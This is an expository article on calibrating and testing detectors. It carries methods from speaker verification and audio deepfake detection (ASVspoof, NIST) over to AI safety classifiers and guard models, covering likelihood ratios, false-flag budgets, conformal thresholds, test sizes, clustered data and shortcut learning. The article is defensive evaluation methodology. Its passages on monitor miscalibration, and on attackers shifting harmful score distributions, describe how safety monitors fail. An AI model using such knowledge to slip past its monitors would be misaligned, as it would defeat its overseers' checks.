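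*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) recommends that speaker verification software supply the likelihood ratio and that its user supply the prior and the error costs. The software can't work out the prior because a recording doesn't show how often impostors phone a particular bank.

Many safety classifiers report a probability of harm instead of a ratio, and that probability depends on the prevalence of harm in the training data. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a reported 90% corresponds to a ratio of 9. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, the same exchange has a probability of harm of only 0.9%. For this classifier, flagging at 50%, the usual default, amounts to setting β to 1. Dividing the reported odds by the odds of harm in the training data recovers the ratio. *WeDefense*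 (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, describes such a correction for the proportions of genuine and fake speech in training.

All this works only if the likelihood ratios (LRs) are accurate. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) state the requirement as "the LR of the LR is the LR". If someone measures, on fresh test data, how many times more often a reported ratio occurs in one class than in the other, the result should equal that ratio.

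The ratios of harmless exchanges must therefore average 1, so no more than one in 100 can have a ratio of 100 or more. A developer can check this with harmless traffic alone. If 3% of it gets ratios above 100, the classifier is overconfident. A classifier that passes may still be poorly calibrated, because the check uses no harmful exchanges.

### What a badly set threshold costs

Actual cost is the detection cost at a threshold fixed beforehand, normally the Bayes threshold. Minimum cost is the detection cost at the best threshold, chosen with the correct answers known. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on a countermeasure for fake speech, describes the usual way to compute actual cost, which sets the threshold from the stated priors and costs without adjusting it for the individual system. The difference between actual and minimum cost is how much poor calibration adds to the detection cost at that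 β.

A detector can have a small gap at one β and a large one at another. The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) covers the whole range with one number. With r as the reported likelihood ratio, it is:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/r) over harmful trials + average of log₂(1 + r) over harmless trials]

Cllr is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a detector that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1.

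| Trial | Truth | Reported ratio | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 100 | 0.014 |
| B | Harmful | 1 | 1.000 |
| C | Harmless | 1/100 | 0.014 |

The penalty averages 0.507 bits over the harmful trials and is 0.014 bits for trial C, the harmless one. Cllr is the mean of the two, 0.26. If the classifier had reported a ratio of 100 for trial C, the penalty for that trial would have been 6.66 bits and Cllr would have been 3.58, far worse than the Cllr of 1 for a classifier that always reports a ratio of 1.

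### The winner that accepted every fake

The fifth ASVspoof challenge, in 2024, showed how large the gap can be. Higher scores there are stronger evidence of genuine speech, so the sign of the threshold is reversed. With β set to 1.9, a countermeasure should accept an utterance as genuine if its log-likelihood ratio is above −log 1.9, or −0.64. The normalised cost is 1.9 times the share of genuine speech rejected plus the share of fakes accepted.

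In the open condition, where teams could use outside data and pre-trained models, team T45's entry separated genuine from fake speech better than any other, with an EER of 2.59% and a minimum cost of 0.075. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it in *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge*. They trained detectors of three designs on four datasets each and took a weighted sum of the 12 scores. They chose the weights by hand from each detector's results on part of the evaluation data.

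Its actual cost was 1.000. The scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the prescribed threshold of −0.64, so the system accepted all the genuine speech and all the fakes, as if there had been no countermeasure. The range of the scores also explains its Cllr of 0.79. Even a perfect detector that gave every genuine utterance a 1 and every fake a 0 would have a Cllr of 0.73, because a log-likelihood ratio of 0 means complete uncertainty and a log-likelihood ratio of 1 means only mild confidence.

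In the open-condition results that *ASVspoof 5* lists, 14 of the 34 entries had an actual cost of exactly 1.0000, including three of the top four, so T45 was not unusual. In the closed condition, where teams could train only on the organisers' data, T24 stood out for its calibration.

| Entry | Condition and official rank | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | Open, 1st | 2.59% | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 0.79 |
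| T27 | Open, 3rd | 3.42% | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 0.19 |
| T32 | Closed, 1st | 8.61% | 0.2436 | 0.9956 | 0.95 |
| T24 | Closed, 3rd | 10.43% | 0.2975 | 0.2976 | 0.42 |

T24 had four times the EER of T45, but at the prescribed threshold T24 would have protected a user and T45 would not. The official ranking did not reflect this because it used minimum cost. The organisers had encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but had not required them. If the ranking had used actual cost, T24 would have come first in the closed condition and T27 in the open one.

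Ranking by minimum cost is defensible in a contest between detection methods. Separating real from fake speech is the hard part, and a ranking by actual cost would have put the system that did this best near the bottom because of a fault that takes minutes to correct. This defence doesn't apply when someone is choosing a product, because they will use the scores as delivered. NIST's scoring of speaker verification has long depended on calibration. As van Leeuwen and Brümmer recount, its 2012 evaluation replaced yes-or-no decisions with likelihood ratios and measured cost at two settings, so a team could no longer do well by tuning one threshold.

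The usual fix is to multiply every score by one constant and add another, choosing both constants by logistic regression on trials with known answers. For example, if T45's best cut-off had been 0.6, multiplying by 10 and subtracting 6.64 would have moved it to −0.64. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, the EER or the minimum cost. Chen and colleagues had used logistic regression to calibrate the speaker-verification scores in their entry for the other track.

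The benefit of recalibration depends on the data used to fit it. *WeDefense* reports a test of recalibration on two countermeasures, with the constants fitted on the ASVspoof 5 development data. On the evaluation data, recalibration reduced the actual cost of the better countermeasure from 0.417 to 0.224 and that of the weaker one from 0.887 to 0.723. On the development data, the two costs fell much further, to 0.047 and 0.283. The evaluation data contain different attacks, which are harder to detect and can also make the calibration less accurate. No change of scale can reduce the actual cost below the minimum cost.

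Commercial detectors still have this problem. The detector in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) returns a capped probability instead of a log-likelihood ratio, so the paper warns that the detector's actual cost and Cllr describe the deployed system, not the best it could do. The ASVspoof organisers' longer 2026 paper on the challenge, *ASVspoof 5*, includes a study of calibration.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

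To use a Bayes threshold for a safety classifier, a developer would need likelihood ratios that are accurate at values around 100 or 1,000. Published measurements suggest that current open classifiers, often called guard models, don't provide such ratios.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 guard models on seven datasets they had not used to train their own model. Their measures included expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood. ECE groups answers by the model's reported confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Negative log-likelihood is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Like Cllr, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that always answered 50% would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69.

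| Guard model | ECE, percentage points | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B have similar expected calibration error (ECE), but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood is four times ShieldGemma's and more than twice that of a classifier that always outputs 50%. Since Llama Guard 4 is right in most cases, it must assign a probability very close to 1 to the wrong label in many of the others.

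LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, did best on both measures. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then takes the difference of the logarithms. The result is an estimated log-likelihood ratio rather than a predicted verdict. Its ECE still ranged from 1.9 points on one dataset to 16 on another. Lek and colleagues also found that LLaDA-Guard gave few wrong answers with more than 90% confidence, while Qwen3Guard, one of the best models at ranking unsafe text above safe text, gave substantially more.

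Raising the threshold does not remove such errors. In a test on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attacks, WildGuard flagged one prompt with 99.4% confidence. If the model's probabilities are based on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, that corresponds to a ratio of about 180, well above a threshold set for β = 100.

ECE is a poor guide to strict thresholds because nearly all traffic scores far below them. Suppose the invented classifier that flags 1,899 exchanges in a million, 900 of them correctly, reports a 99% probability of harm for everything it flags, although only 47% of those exchanges are harmful. Suppose also that its probabilities for all other exchanges are exactly right. The gap for flagged exchanges is 52 points, but they make up only 0.19% of the traffic, so the ECE is less than 0.1 points. That would be almost ninety times better than LLaDA-Guard's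 average, even though most of what the classifier flags is harmless. Comparing actual cost at the β the service intends to use with minimum cost would reveal the overconfidence.

### Fixing the false flags instead

One way to set a threshold on scores like these is to ignore their intended meaning and find the value that flags a tolerable share of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Because WildChat contains some harmful requests, this fixes the overall flag rate rather than the false positive rate.

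Developers can set such a budget without estimating prevalence or collecting realistic harmful conversations, which are scarce. If a service has a fixed number of human reviewers, its operators can also estimate how much work the budget will create for them.

Brümmer and colleagues reject setting the threshold to fix the false-accept rate in speaker verification. They say this may be easier than using calibrated likelihood ratios, but is not safer or better. They argue that the false-accept rate is fixed only on the data used to choose the threshold, and can change on any other data. A badly chosen rate also does as much damage as a badly chosen prior. And a fixed threshold on a raw score can't adjust to changes in prevalence or costs, as a Bayes threshold can.

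A test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) confirms the objection about new data. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, after conversations marked as toxic were removed. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, filtered in the same way. Flagging only 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

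Brümmer and colleagues add that a fixed rate can't be tested on independent data, because both error rates may change there. This is their weakest argument, since the comparison of WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M is such a test and usefully shows how far the budget was exceeded. Calibrated ratios can also fail on new data. In Brümmer and colleagues' own demonstration, one verifier's calibration collapsed on very clean speech, although its EER there was only about 0.1%.

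Conformal calibration turns the budget into a guarantee, under a condition. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen email. They first froze the model and scored 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. For each new email, they then computed:

p = (1 + number of stored emails that score at least as high) / (2,000 + 1)

For a budget of 1%, the system acts when p is 0.01 or less, which means that at most 19 stored emails score at least as high as the new one. If a new legitimate email is exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that it could have been any one of them, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore just under 1%. This holds for any classifier, even one that scores emails poorly.

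Bista and colleagues compared conformal calibration with an ordinary threshold tuned on separate validation data, aiming for a 1% false-flag rate with both. They trained BERT, an older language model, for the task and used the two chat models without further training.

| Model | Distinct scores | False flags, ordinary / conformal | Bad email caught, ordinary / conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% / 0.6% | 99.6% / 99.5% |
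| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 93.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds kept all three models within the allowed false-flag rate, while the ordinary threshold for Claude exceeded it fourfold. Staying within the limit greatly reduced the share of bad email GPT-4o caught, because the model gave only ten different scores and the threshold had to jump from a false-flag rate of 1.5% to one of 0.1%. Two standard recalibration methods changed no decisions for either chat model, because rescaling can't separate emails with the same score. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers gave 105 distinct scores, and the model then caught 73.2% of bad email at a false-flag rate of 0.5%.

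The guarantee has limits that matter for chat safety. It doesn't cover misses, so a classifier that flagged nothing would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over possible sets of stored emails, so an unlucky set can push the false-flag rate over the budget. With only 100 stored emails, BERT's false-flag rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and Bista and colleagues recommend storing at least 1,000. When they stored legitimate email from one source and tested on another, BERT's false-flag rate rose to 2.1%. With the sources swapped, GPT-4o's reached 1.7%.

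Such changes matter most for strict budgets. If the distribution of legitimate traffic shifts by some amount, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the guaranteed limit rises by the same amount. A shift of one percentage point could double a false-flag rate of 1%, but it could multiply a rate of 0.1% by eleven. The argument from ranks applies to conversations as well as email. However, Bista and colleagues tested only email, and most of their bad email was spam, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well dangerous conversations would be detected.

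### When prevalence and costs are guesses

Nobody knows the prevalence of dangerous conversations, or the cost of missing one, to within a factor of ten. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2%, bell-shaped score distributions and perfect calibration. The table gives its normalised cost when the true β is 10, 100 or 1,000, with a Bayes threshold set for β = 100 and with two fixed budgets.

| True β | Best possible | Bayes threshold for β = 100 | Budget of 0.1% | Budget of 0.05% |
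|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.71 |

The Bayes threshold for β = 100 and the budget of 0.1% give nearly the same results, which supports Brümmer and colleagues' view that a budget is an implicit guess about priors and costs. But the table also shows that a Bayes threshold offers little protection against a bad guess. If β is really 1,000, the threshold for β = 100 makes the detector almost useless, and the stricter budget does better. The advantage of a Bayes threshold is that the developer can compute a new one as soon as a better estimate of β is available.

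Budgets suit the safety problem better than the speech literature allows, for two reasons. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the distribution of scores among harmful exchanges, which attackers deliberately change, whereas a budget depends only on harmless users, who have no reason to evade the classifier. The Bayes rule can also require more blocking than any service would accept. If one exchange in a million is harmful and a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false flag, β is 10, and the rule blocks any exchange with more than a one in 100,000 chance of harm. The detector in the table would then block about 0.45% of harmless traffic, nine times the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system. A developer may reasonably argue that each false flag does more harm as their number grows, because users leave, and that a ceiling on the number reflects this better than a fixed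 penalty for each.

A sensible procedure is therefore to calibrate the scores as well as the data allow, compute Bayes thresholds for the plausible range of β, and set a false-flag budget as an upper limit. If the budget implies a threshold well outside the computed range, either the budget or the weights assigned to misses and false flags are wrong. The developer can monitor the budget during deployment by counting flags. That count does not reveal a rise in misses, because missed exchanges are not flagged.

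## How many test cases does a claimed error rate need?

A false-flag budget of 0.05% is hard to check. In a test with 2,000 harmless conversations, a classifier that exactly meets the budget will wrongly flag one on average. More than a third of the time it will flag none and look perfect, and about one time in twelve it will flag three or more and appear to have at least three times the budgeted error rate. Speech researchers plan their tests with two rules of thumb, one for tests that produce errors and one for tests that produce none.

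### Thirty errors, or none at all

Under George Doddington's rule of 30, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives the example of 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, which puts the true rate between 0.7% and 1.3% with 90% confidence.

The rule comes from the binomial distribution. When errors are rare and independent, their number varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. In a normal distribution, 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. With k errors, the margin as a fraction of the measured rate is therefore:

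margin = 1.645 / √k

The margin depends on the number of errors, k, and is 0.30 when k = 30. A low error rate therefore requires a large test. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, a developer needs 30 / 0.0005 = 60,000 harmless conversations to expect 30 false flags.

Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, lists how many errors other margins require. Dividing his numbers by 0.0005 gives the harmless conversations needed to measure a false-flag rate of 0.05%:

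| Confidence | Within 30% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60,000 | 146,000 | 552,000 |
| 95% | 100,000 | 206,000 | 772,000 |
| 99% | 184,000 | 374,000 | 1,360,000 |

Miss rates are usually much higher, so measuring them takes fewer cases. About 300 harmful conversations are enough to measure a miss rate of 10% to within 30%. But harmful conversations are scarce, and a developer who reports the miss rate for each attack family needs about 300 from each.

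The developer should calculate the size of the test from the error rate they expect and then run the whole test. Iyer warns against reading the rule as advice to keep testing until 30 errors have appeared, because the size of the test would then depend on luck and nobody could plan it.

When a test of N independent trials produces no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no false flags in 10,000 independent harmless conversations can therefore claim a false-flag rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9, and the same test supports only a rate below about 0.07%.

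By the rule of three, 6,000 conversations without a false flag would support a claim that the false-flag rate is at most 0.05%. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 5% chance of producing no false flags in a test that size. Even a classifier with a fifth of that rate would produce at least one, and so fail the test, almost half the time. The larger test is better for most purposes because it gives an estimate whether or not errors occur.

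For comparison, Tehabsim and colleagues' 1% setting is based on five false flags in 500 prompts. At 90% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of false flags from about 0.4% to 2.1%.

### Why 60,000 conversations can be worth 600

Both rules assume that trials are independent, which they rarely are in speaker verification. After NIST cut the prior to 0.001 in 2010, Martin and Greenberg used the rule of 30 to calculate that each test condition needed about 30,000 trials with non-matching speakers to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The participants asked for more, and NIST provided about 300,000 where it could, enough to expect 30 false alarms at a rate of 0.01%.

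One of NIST's two speech collections that year had 430 speakers and the other had 166. NIST made the extra trials by using all possible pairs of speakers of the same sex. If one woman's voice resembles many others, she can cause false alarms in hundreds of these trials, and a test without her would have given a lower false alarm rate.

Mansfield and Wayman note that 30,000 strictly independent impostor trials would require 30,000 impostors. If each person could take part in only one trial, 430 speakers would provide only 215 impostor trials. Comparing every speaker with every other gives a more precise result than 215 trials, but a much less precise one than 300,000 separate pairs of people, with nobody in more than one pair. *Data Dependency on Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Wu, Martin and colleagues, 2012) found that the dependence between trials that share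 speakers increased the standard errors of the detection cost and made them more variable.

Conversations cluster in similar ways. A toxicologist might have 200 conversations about poisons with a chatbot, and a classifier that flags one of them will probably flag others. Prompts on the same topic or from the same template also tend to pass or fail together. The published SAA jailbreaks share one underlying request, so they were closer to one test case than to many for estimating a detection rate.

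Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each user contributes m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two conversations by the same user, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of conversations / design effect

When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one of a user's harmless conversations will be falsely flagged, given that another one was. The table shows three tests of 60,000 harmless conversations, with an invented ρ of 0.1 and a false-flag rate of 0.05%.

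| Source of the conversations | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 users, one each | 1 | 60,000 | ±30% |
| 3,000 users, 20 each | 2.9 | about 20,700 | ±51% |
| 60 prompt templates, 1,000 each | 100.9 | about 600 | Too wide to be useful |

If results from the same user or template were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the effective sample size would be the number of users or templates. A benchmark that uses software to generate tens of thousands of prompts from a few dozen templates can therefore be too small to measure a low false-flag rate.

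Collecting several trials from each person still makes sense when people are expensive to recruit. In an example by Mansfield and Wayman, the same effort yields either six attempts from each of 200 volunteers or one from each of 240. By the formula above, the 1,200 related attempts are more informative than the 240 independent ones unless ρ exceeds 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman recommend recruiting as many people as possible first, then collecting several samples from each, preferably on different days. A chat service already has its users, so it usually doesn't need more than one or two conversations from each.

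### The cluster bootstrap

Most developers don't know ρ, and users differ in how many conversations they have. The bootstrap avoids both problems by estimating the uncertainty from the test data. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends it because it makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the form of the metric. It works for a detection cost as well as for an error rate.

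The ordinary bootstrap draws single test cases at random. The cluster bootstrap draws whole users:

1. Group the harmless test conversations by user.
2. Draw users at random until there are as many as in the original test, returning each one to the pool after the draw. Some users will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Take all the conversations of every user drawn, counting them twice for a user who came up twice, and calculate the false-flag rate.
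4. Repeat the second and third steps at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% confidence interval.

*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) compares the two methods on simulated speech recognition test sets with a known true difference between two systems. With cases grouped in blocks of 5 or 30, resampling whole blocks gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, however strong the correlation within blocks. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals fell far short of that rate whenever the cases within a block were correlated.

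The cluster bootstrap can also compare two classifiers. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), which looked for lung disease in the voices of 67 people, evaluated two versions of its detector on the same participants in each resample and recorded the difference. An unusually hard set of participants affects both versions, so most of its effect cancels out. Comparing two separate confidence intervals would have greatly overstated the uncertainty in the difference.

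Developers should also set the threshold on one group of users and measure the error rates on another. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) used about half of its data to train a detector, a quarter to choose features and operating points, and a quarter for the reported results, with no speaker appearing in more than one part.

The method fails when the test contains no false flags, because every resample then also has none and the interval has zero width. The rule of three still works, but the cautious choice for N is the number of users. If 500 users supplied 10,000 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none, the upper limit is 0.03% if the conversations are independent, and 0.6% if all of a user's conversations pass or fail together. The interval is also unreliable if a few users account for all the flags. Conversations can also cluster by topic or template,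 so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for each grouping, including by user, and report the widest interval. Red-team tests have the same problem when each attacker makes many attempts.

### Goats, lambs and wolves

Trials from the same speaker are correlated partly because some voices are harder to recognise than others. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, looked for such differences in NIST's 1998 evaluation and described four types of speaker:

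- Sheep are ordinary speakers, for whom the systems work well.
- Goats are hard to recognise and cause many of the misses.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, so systems often mistake other people for them.
- Wolves are good at imitating, so systems often mistake them for other people.

The "wolves" were people whose voices resembled many others, since nobody in the evaluation was trying to deceive the systems. Doddington and colleagues used only recordings of women made with one type of telephone microphone, to exclude other causes of differences in scores. They tested the hypothesis that a system's scores didn't depend on who was speaking, and rejected it for goats, lambs and wolves, each at the 1% significance level.

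Doddington and colleagues also ranked 39 of the women by how goat-like their scores were, and found that the top quarter accounted for 75% of the misses. That figure rests on about five misses at most, because the data contained 535 trials in which the speakers matched and the miss rate at the chosen threshold was 1%. The significance tests are much better evidence because they used all the scores. The researchers thought the animals were unlikely to be distinct classes and suspected a continuum. They also said that some of the differences might come from people's telephones.

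The paper also cites a more worrying result for test designers from the previous year's data, where different random selections of speakers changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of nine at the same miss rate. A developer who tested on a single small group of speakers could have been wrong by about that much without making any mistake in the procedure.

For a safety classifier, a wolf corresponds to a harmless user whose conversations often look dangerous, and a goat to a kind of harmful request that the classifier regularly misses.

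Voice systems also make more errors for some groups than for others. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) found worse results for women and for speakers from outside the United States in a popular benchmark built from celebrity videos. It also reports that all 12 systems in a 2013 challenge had higher error rates for women, by 49% on average. The organisers attributed the gap to training data with twice as many men as women. Language also affects error rates. In NIST's 2004 evaluation, for example, the EER was about 3% when a person spoke the same language in both recordings and 8% when the languages differed, according to *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, 2014).

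The evidence for safety classifiers is less direct. Monitors with thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat messages flagged 2% to 3.5% of messages in another collection of real conversations, so the rate depends on who is talking and about what. Kramár and colleagues observe that requests for cyberattacks resemble the daily work of computer security staff, which suggests that monitors falsely flag these staff more often than other users. Neither finding gives a false-flag rate for a particular language, profession or user.

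An average false-flag rate could hide a large difference between groups of users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 of a million harmless conversations (0.05%), and half of these false flags fall on the 1% of conversations that come from security researchers and toxicologists. Their false-flag rate is 2.5%, compared with 0.025% for everyone else. A toxicologist with 20 conversations a week would be wrongly flagged about every two weeks. The service can look for such users in its logs by counting flags per user and reviewing the conversations of the users flagged most often.

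A single threshold favours some speakers and penalises others, because their scores have different averages and spreads. Speaker verification partly corrects this with Z-norm, which compares each enrolled speaker with recordings of many other people, then subtracts the average of those scores from the speaker's test scores and divides by their standard deviation. Gonzalez-Rodriguez notes that some misalignment always remains, because those recordings never quite match the ones in the test. A safety developer could rescale scores in the same way for each language, using harmless conversations in that language. Rescaling them for each user would be dangerous, because an attacker could raise their own baseline by sending many borderline requests.

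### Averaging over groups

NIST's 2024 score gave equal weight to eight groups of audio trials, divided by the speaker's sex and by whether the two recordings matched in language and in source (telephone or video). The same thresholds applied to all eight groups, so a system could not score well by setting a separate one for each.

A system with a normalised cost of 0.2 in seven groups and 1.0 in the eighth, where it is useless, has the same average as a system with a cost of 0.3 in every group. NIST's partitions also leave out several factors that varied in the test. Recordings of 5 seconds and 60 seconds fall into the same group, as do speakers with one enrolment sample and speakers with three. The language split is based only on whether the languages match, so a system could do badly in Tunisian Arabic and well in French without the official score showing it.

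A developer can publish the result for every group, but each group then needs enough errors for a reliable estimate. Eight groups at a false-flag rate of 0.05% require 8 × 60,000 = 480,000 harmless conversations. If a developer divides 60,000 conversations among the eight groups, each group will have fewer than four false flags on average. Even if the classifier treated all groups identically, the worst group would have seven or more about half the time, nearly twice the average. Without confidence intervals, this chance difference would look like discrimination.

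The choice between averaging over conversations and averaging over people also matters. Mansfield and Wayman average over people because averaging over attempts gives heavy users more weight. Both figures are useful for a chat service. The rate per conversation determines human reviewers' workload, and the average rate per user shows how often the classifier interferes with a typical person's use of the service.

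### When the labels are wrong

More test cases reduce random error but not the error caused by wrong labels. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 60,000 conversations labelled harmless, of which 60 (0.1%) are actually harmful. The classifier flags 0.05% of harmless conversations and misses 10% of harmful ones. It therefore flags about 30 harmless conversations and 54 mislabelled ones, and the developer counts all 84 as false flags. The measured false-flag rate is 0.14%, almost three times the true rate. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured rate of 0.1%, because it would flag all 60 mislabelled conversations.

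Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Here is the same test with a second classifier that is worse on both kinds of error:

| | True false-flag rate | Miss rate | Real false flags | Mislabelled conversations flagged | Measured false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.05% | 10% | 30 | 54 | 0.14% |
| Second classifier | 0.08% | 50% | 48 | 30 | 0.13% |

The second classifier appears to have fewer false flags because it fails to notice the harmful conversations that the labellers also overlooked.

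Biometric tests also suffer from mislabelled data. Mansfield and Wayman warn that error rates in data collection "may easily exceed those of the biometric device", for instance when a volunteer types the wrong PIN or presents the wrong finger. Harm labels are probably less accurate, since they depend on judgement. An error rate of one in a thousand would be very good for human labellers, but it would still be twice the false-flag rate in question.

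The developer can correct the count by rechecking only the 84 flagged conversations, rather than relabeling all 60,000, because only flagged conversations can be false flags. Mansfield and Wayman would object if this were done carelessly, because they insist that testers exclude data only for reasons fixed in advance and unrelated to the scores. Reviewers who know that the classifier flagged a conversation may be inclined to agree with it, which would make the classifier look better than it is. The developer should therefore mix the flagged conversations with unflagged ones, hide the scores, and write the criteria beforehand. If reviewers still disagree about 17 of the 84, the measured rate can change by almost 0.03 percentage points depending on who is right, and a larger sample won't resolve the disagreement.

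A service can put an upper limit on its false-flag rate without any labels. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so if harmful traffic is rare, the false-flag rate can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic, which is good evidence that the false-flag rate on that traffic was no higher than about 0.05%. Finding out how much lower it was requires knowing how many of the flags were correct, as does estimating the prevalence of harmful traffic from flags.

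## Why do detectors that pass one benchmark fail the next?

A bigger test gives a more precise error rate, but only for data like the test data. On new data, a detector's scores may all shift but stay in the right order, and a new threshold then fixes the errors. In a worse failure, the scores of the two classes mix together and no threshold separates them. The equal error rate (EER) doesn't depend on the old threshold, so a rise in the EER reveals the second failure.

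A common cause is shortcut learning. In training, a detector picks up any feature that helps predict the labels, including features that correlate with the labels only because of how the dataset was assembled. It then does well on test data with the same flaw and badly on data without it.

### The silence before the first word

The genuine recordings in the 2019 ASVspoof data began and ended with long silences. Most of the fakes didn't, because developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to detect fakes using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate (EER) on the evaluation data was 15.1%.

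They then trained three ordinary detectors, with and without trimming the silence from all recordings.

| Detector | EER, full recordings | EER, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without the silence, all three did worse than the network given only the length of the silence. The table alone doesn't prove that length was the cue, because trimming the silence also removes background noise and traces of the microphone. Synthetic speech may imitate these badly, and Müller and colleagues accept them as legitimate evidence. The length-only network is better evidence because it isolates length.

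On the development data, where the fakes came from the same systems as in training, the trimmed CNN still had an EER of only 0.7%. It could detect familiar fakes by other means, so it needed the silence mainly to detect unfamiliar ones. The evaluation data should have tested it on unfamiliar fakes, but many of the new attacks had the same flaw as the old ones.

The ASVspoof organisers confirmed the problem in their next challenge, described in *ASVspoof 2021* (2022). They removed the non-speech intervals from hidden subsets of the test without telling the teams. The ten best systems did much worse on these subsets, especially against text-to-speech. The shortcut had been less useful against voice conversion, which copies the silences of the original recording. Researchers still use these subsets, for example in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026).

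In the deepfake track of the 2021 challenge, 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10% on the practice data, and the best was below 1%. On the final data, every system's EER exceeded 15%. The organisers had added recordings from two voice-conversion contests, held in 2018 and 2020, and the new fakes seemed the likely cause. To check, they recalculated the EERs with genuine speech from one source at a time, always against all the fakes.

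| Source of the genuine speech | EER of the winning system | EER using only the share of non-speech |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| 2018 contest | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| 2020 contest | 17.0% | 51.1% |

The winning system had little trouble with the new fakes when the genuine speech was familiar, but it failed on genuine speech from new sources. The last column, which the organisers calculated on uncompressed recordings only, suggests why. The share of non-speech separated ASVspoof's genuine recordings from genuine recordings from the 2018 contest with an EER of 11.9%. The detectors had apparently learned, in part, what ASVspoof's genuine recordings were like.

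### Recordings from the internet

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) trained twelve detector designs on the ASVspoof 2019 data and tested them on recordings found online. They collected 17.2 hours of fakes of politicians and celebrities, from clips openly labelled as fake, and 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the same 58 people. They tried to match the genuine clips to the fakes in style, emotion and background noise. RawGAT-ST, the best design on the ASVspoof test, had an equal error rate of 1.2% on that test and 37.2% on the online recordings.

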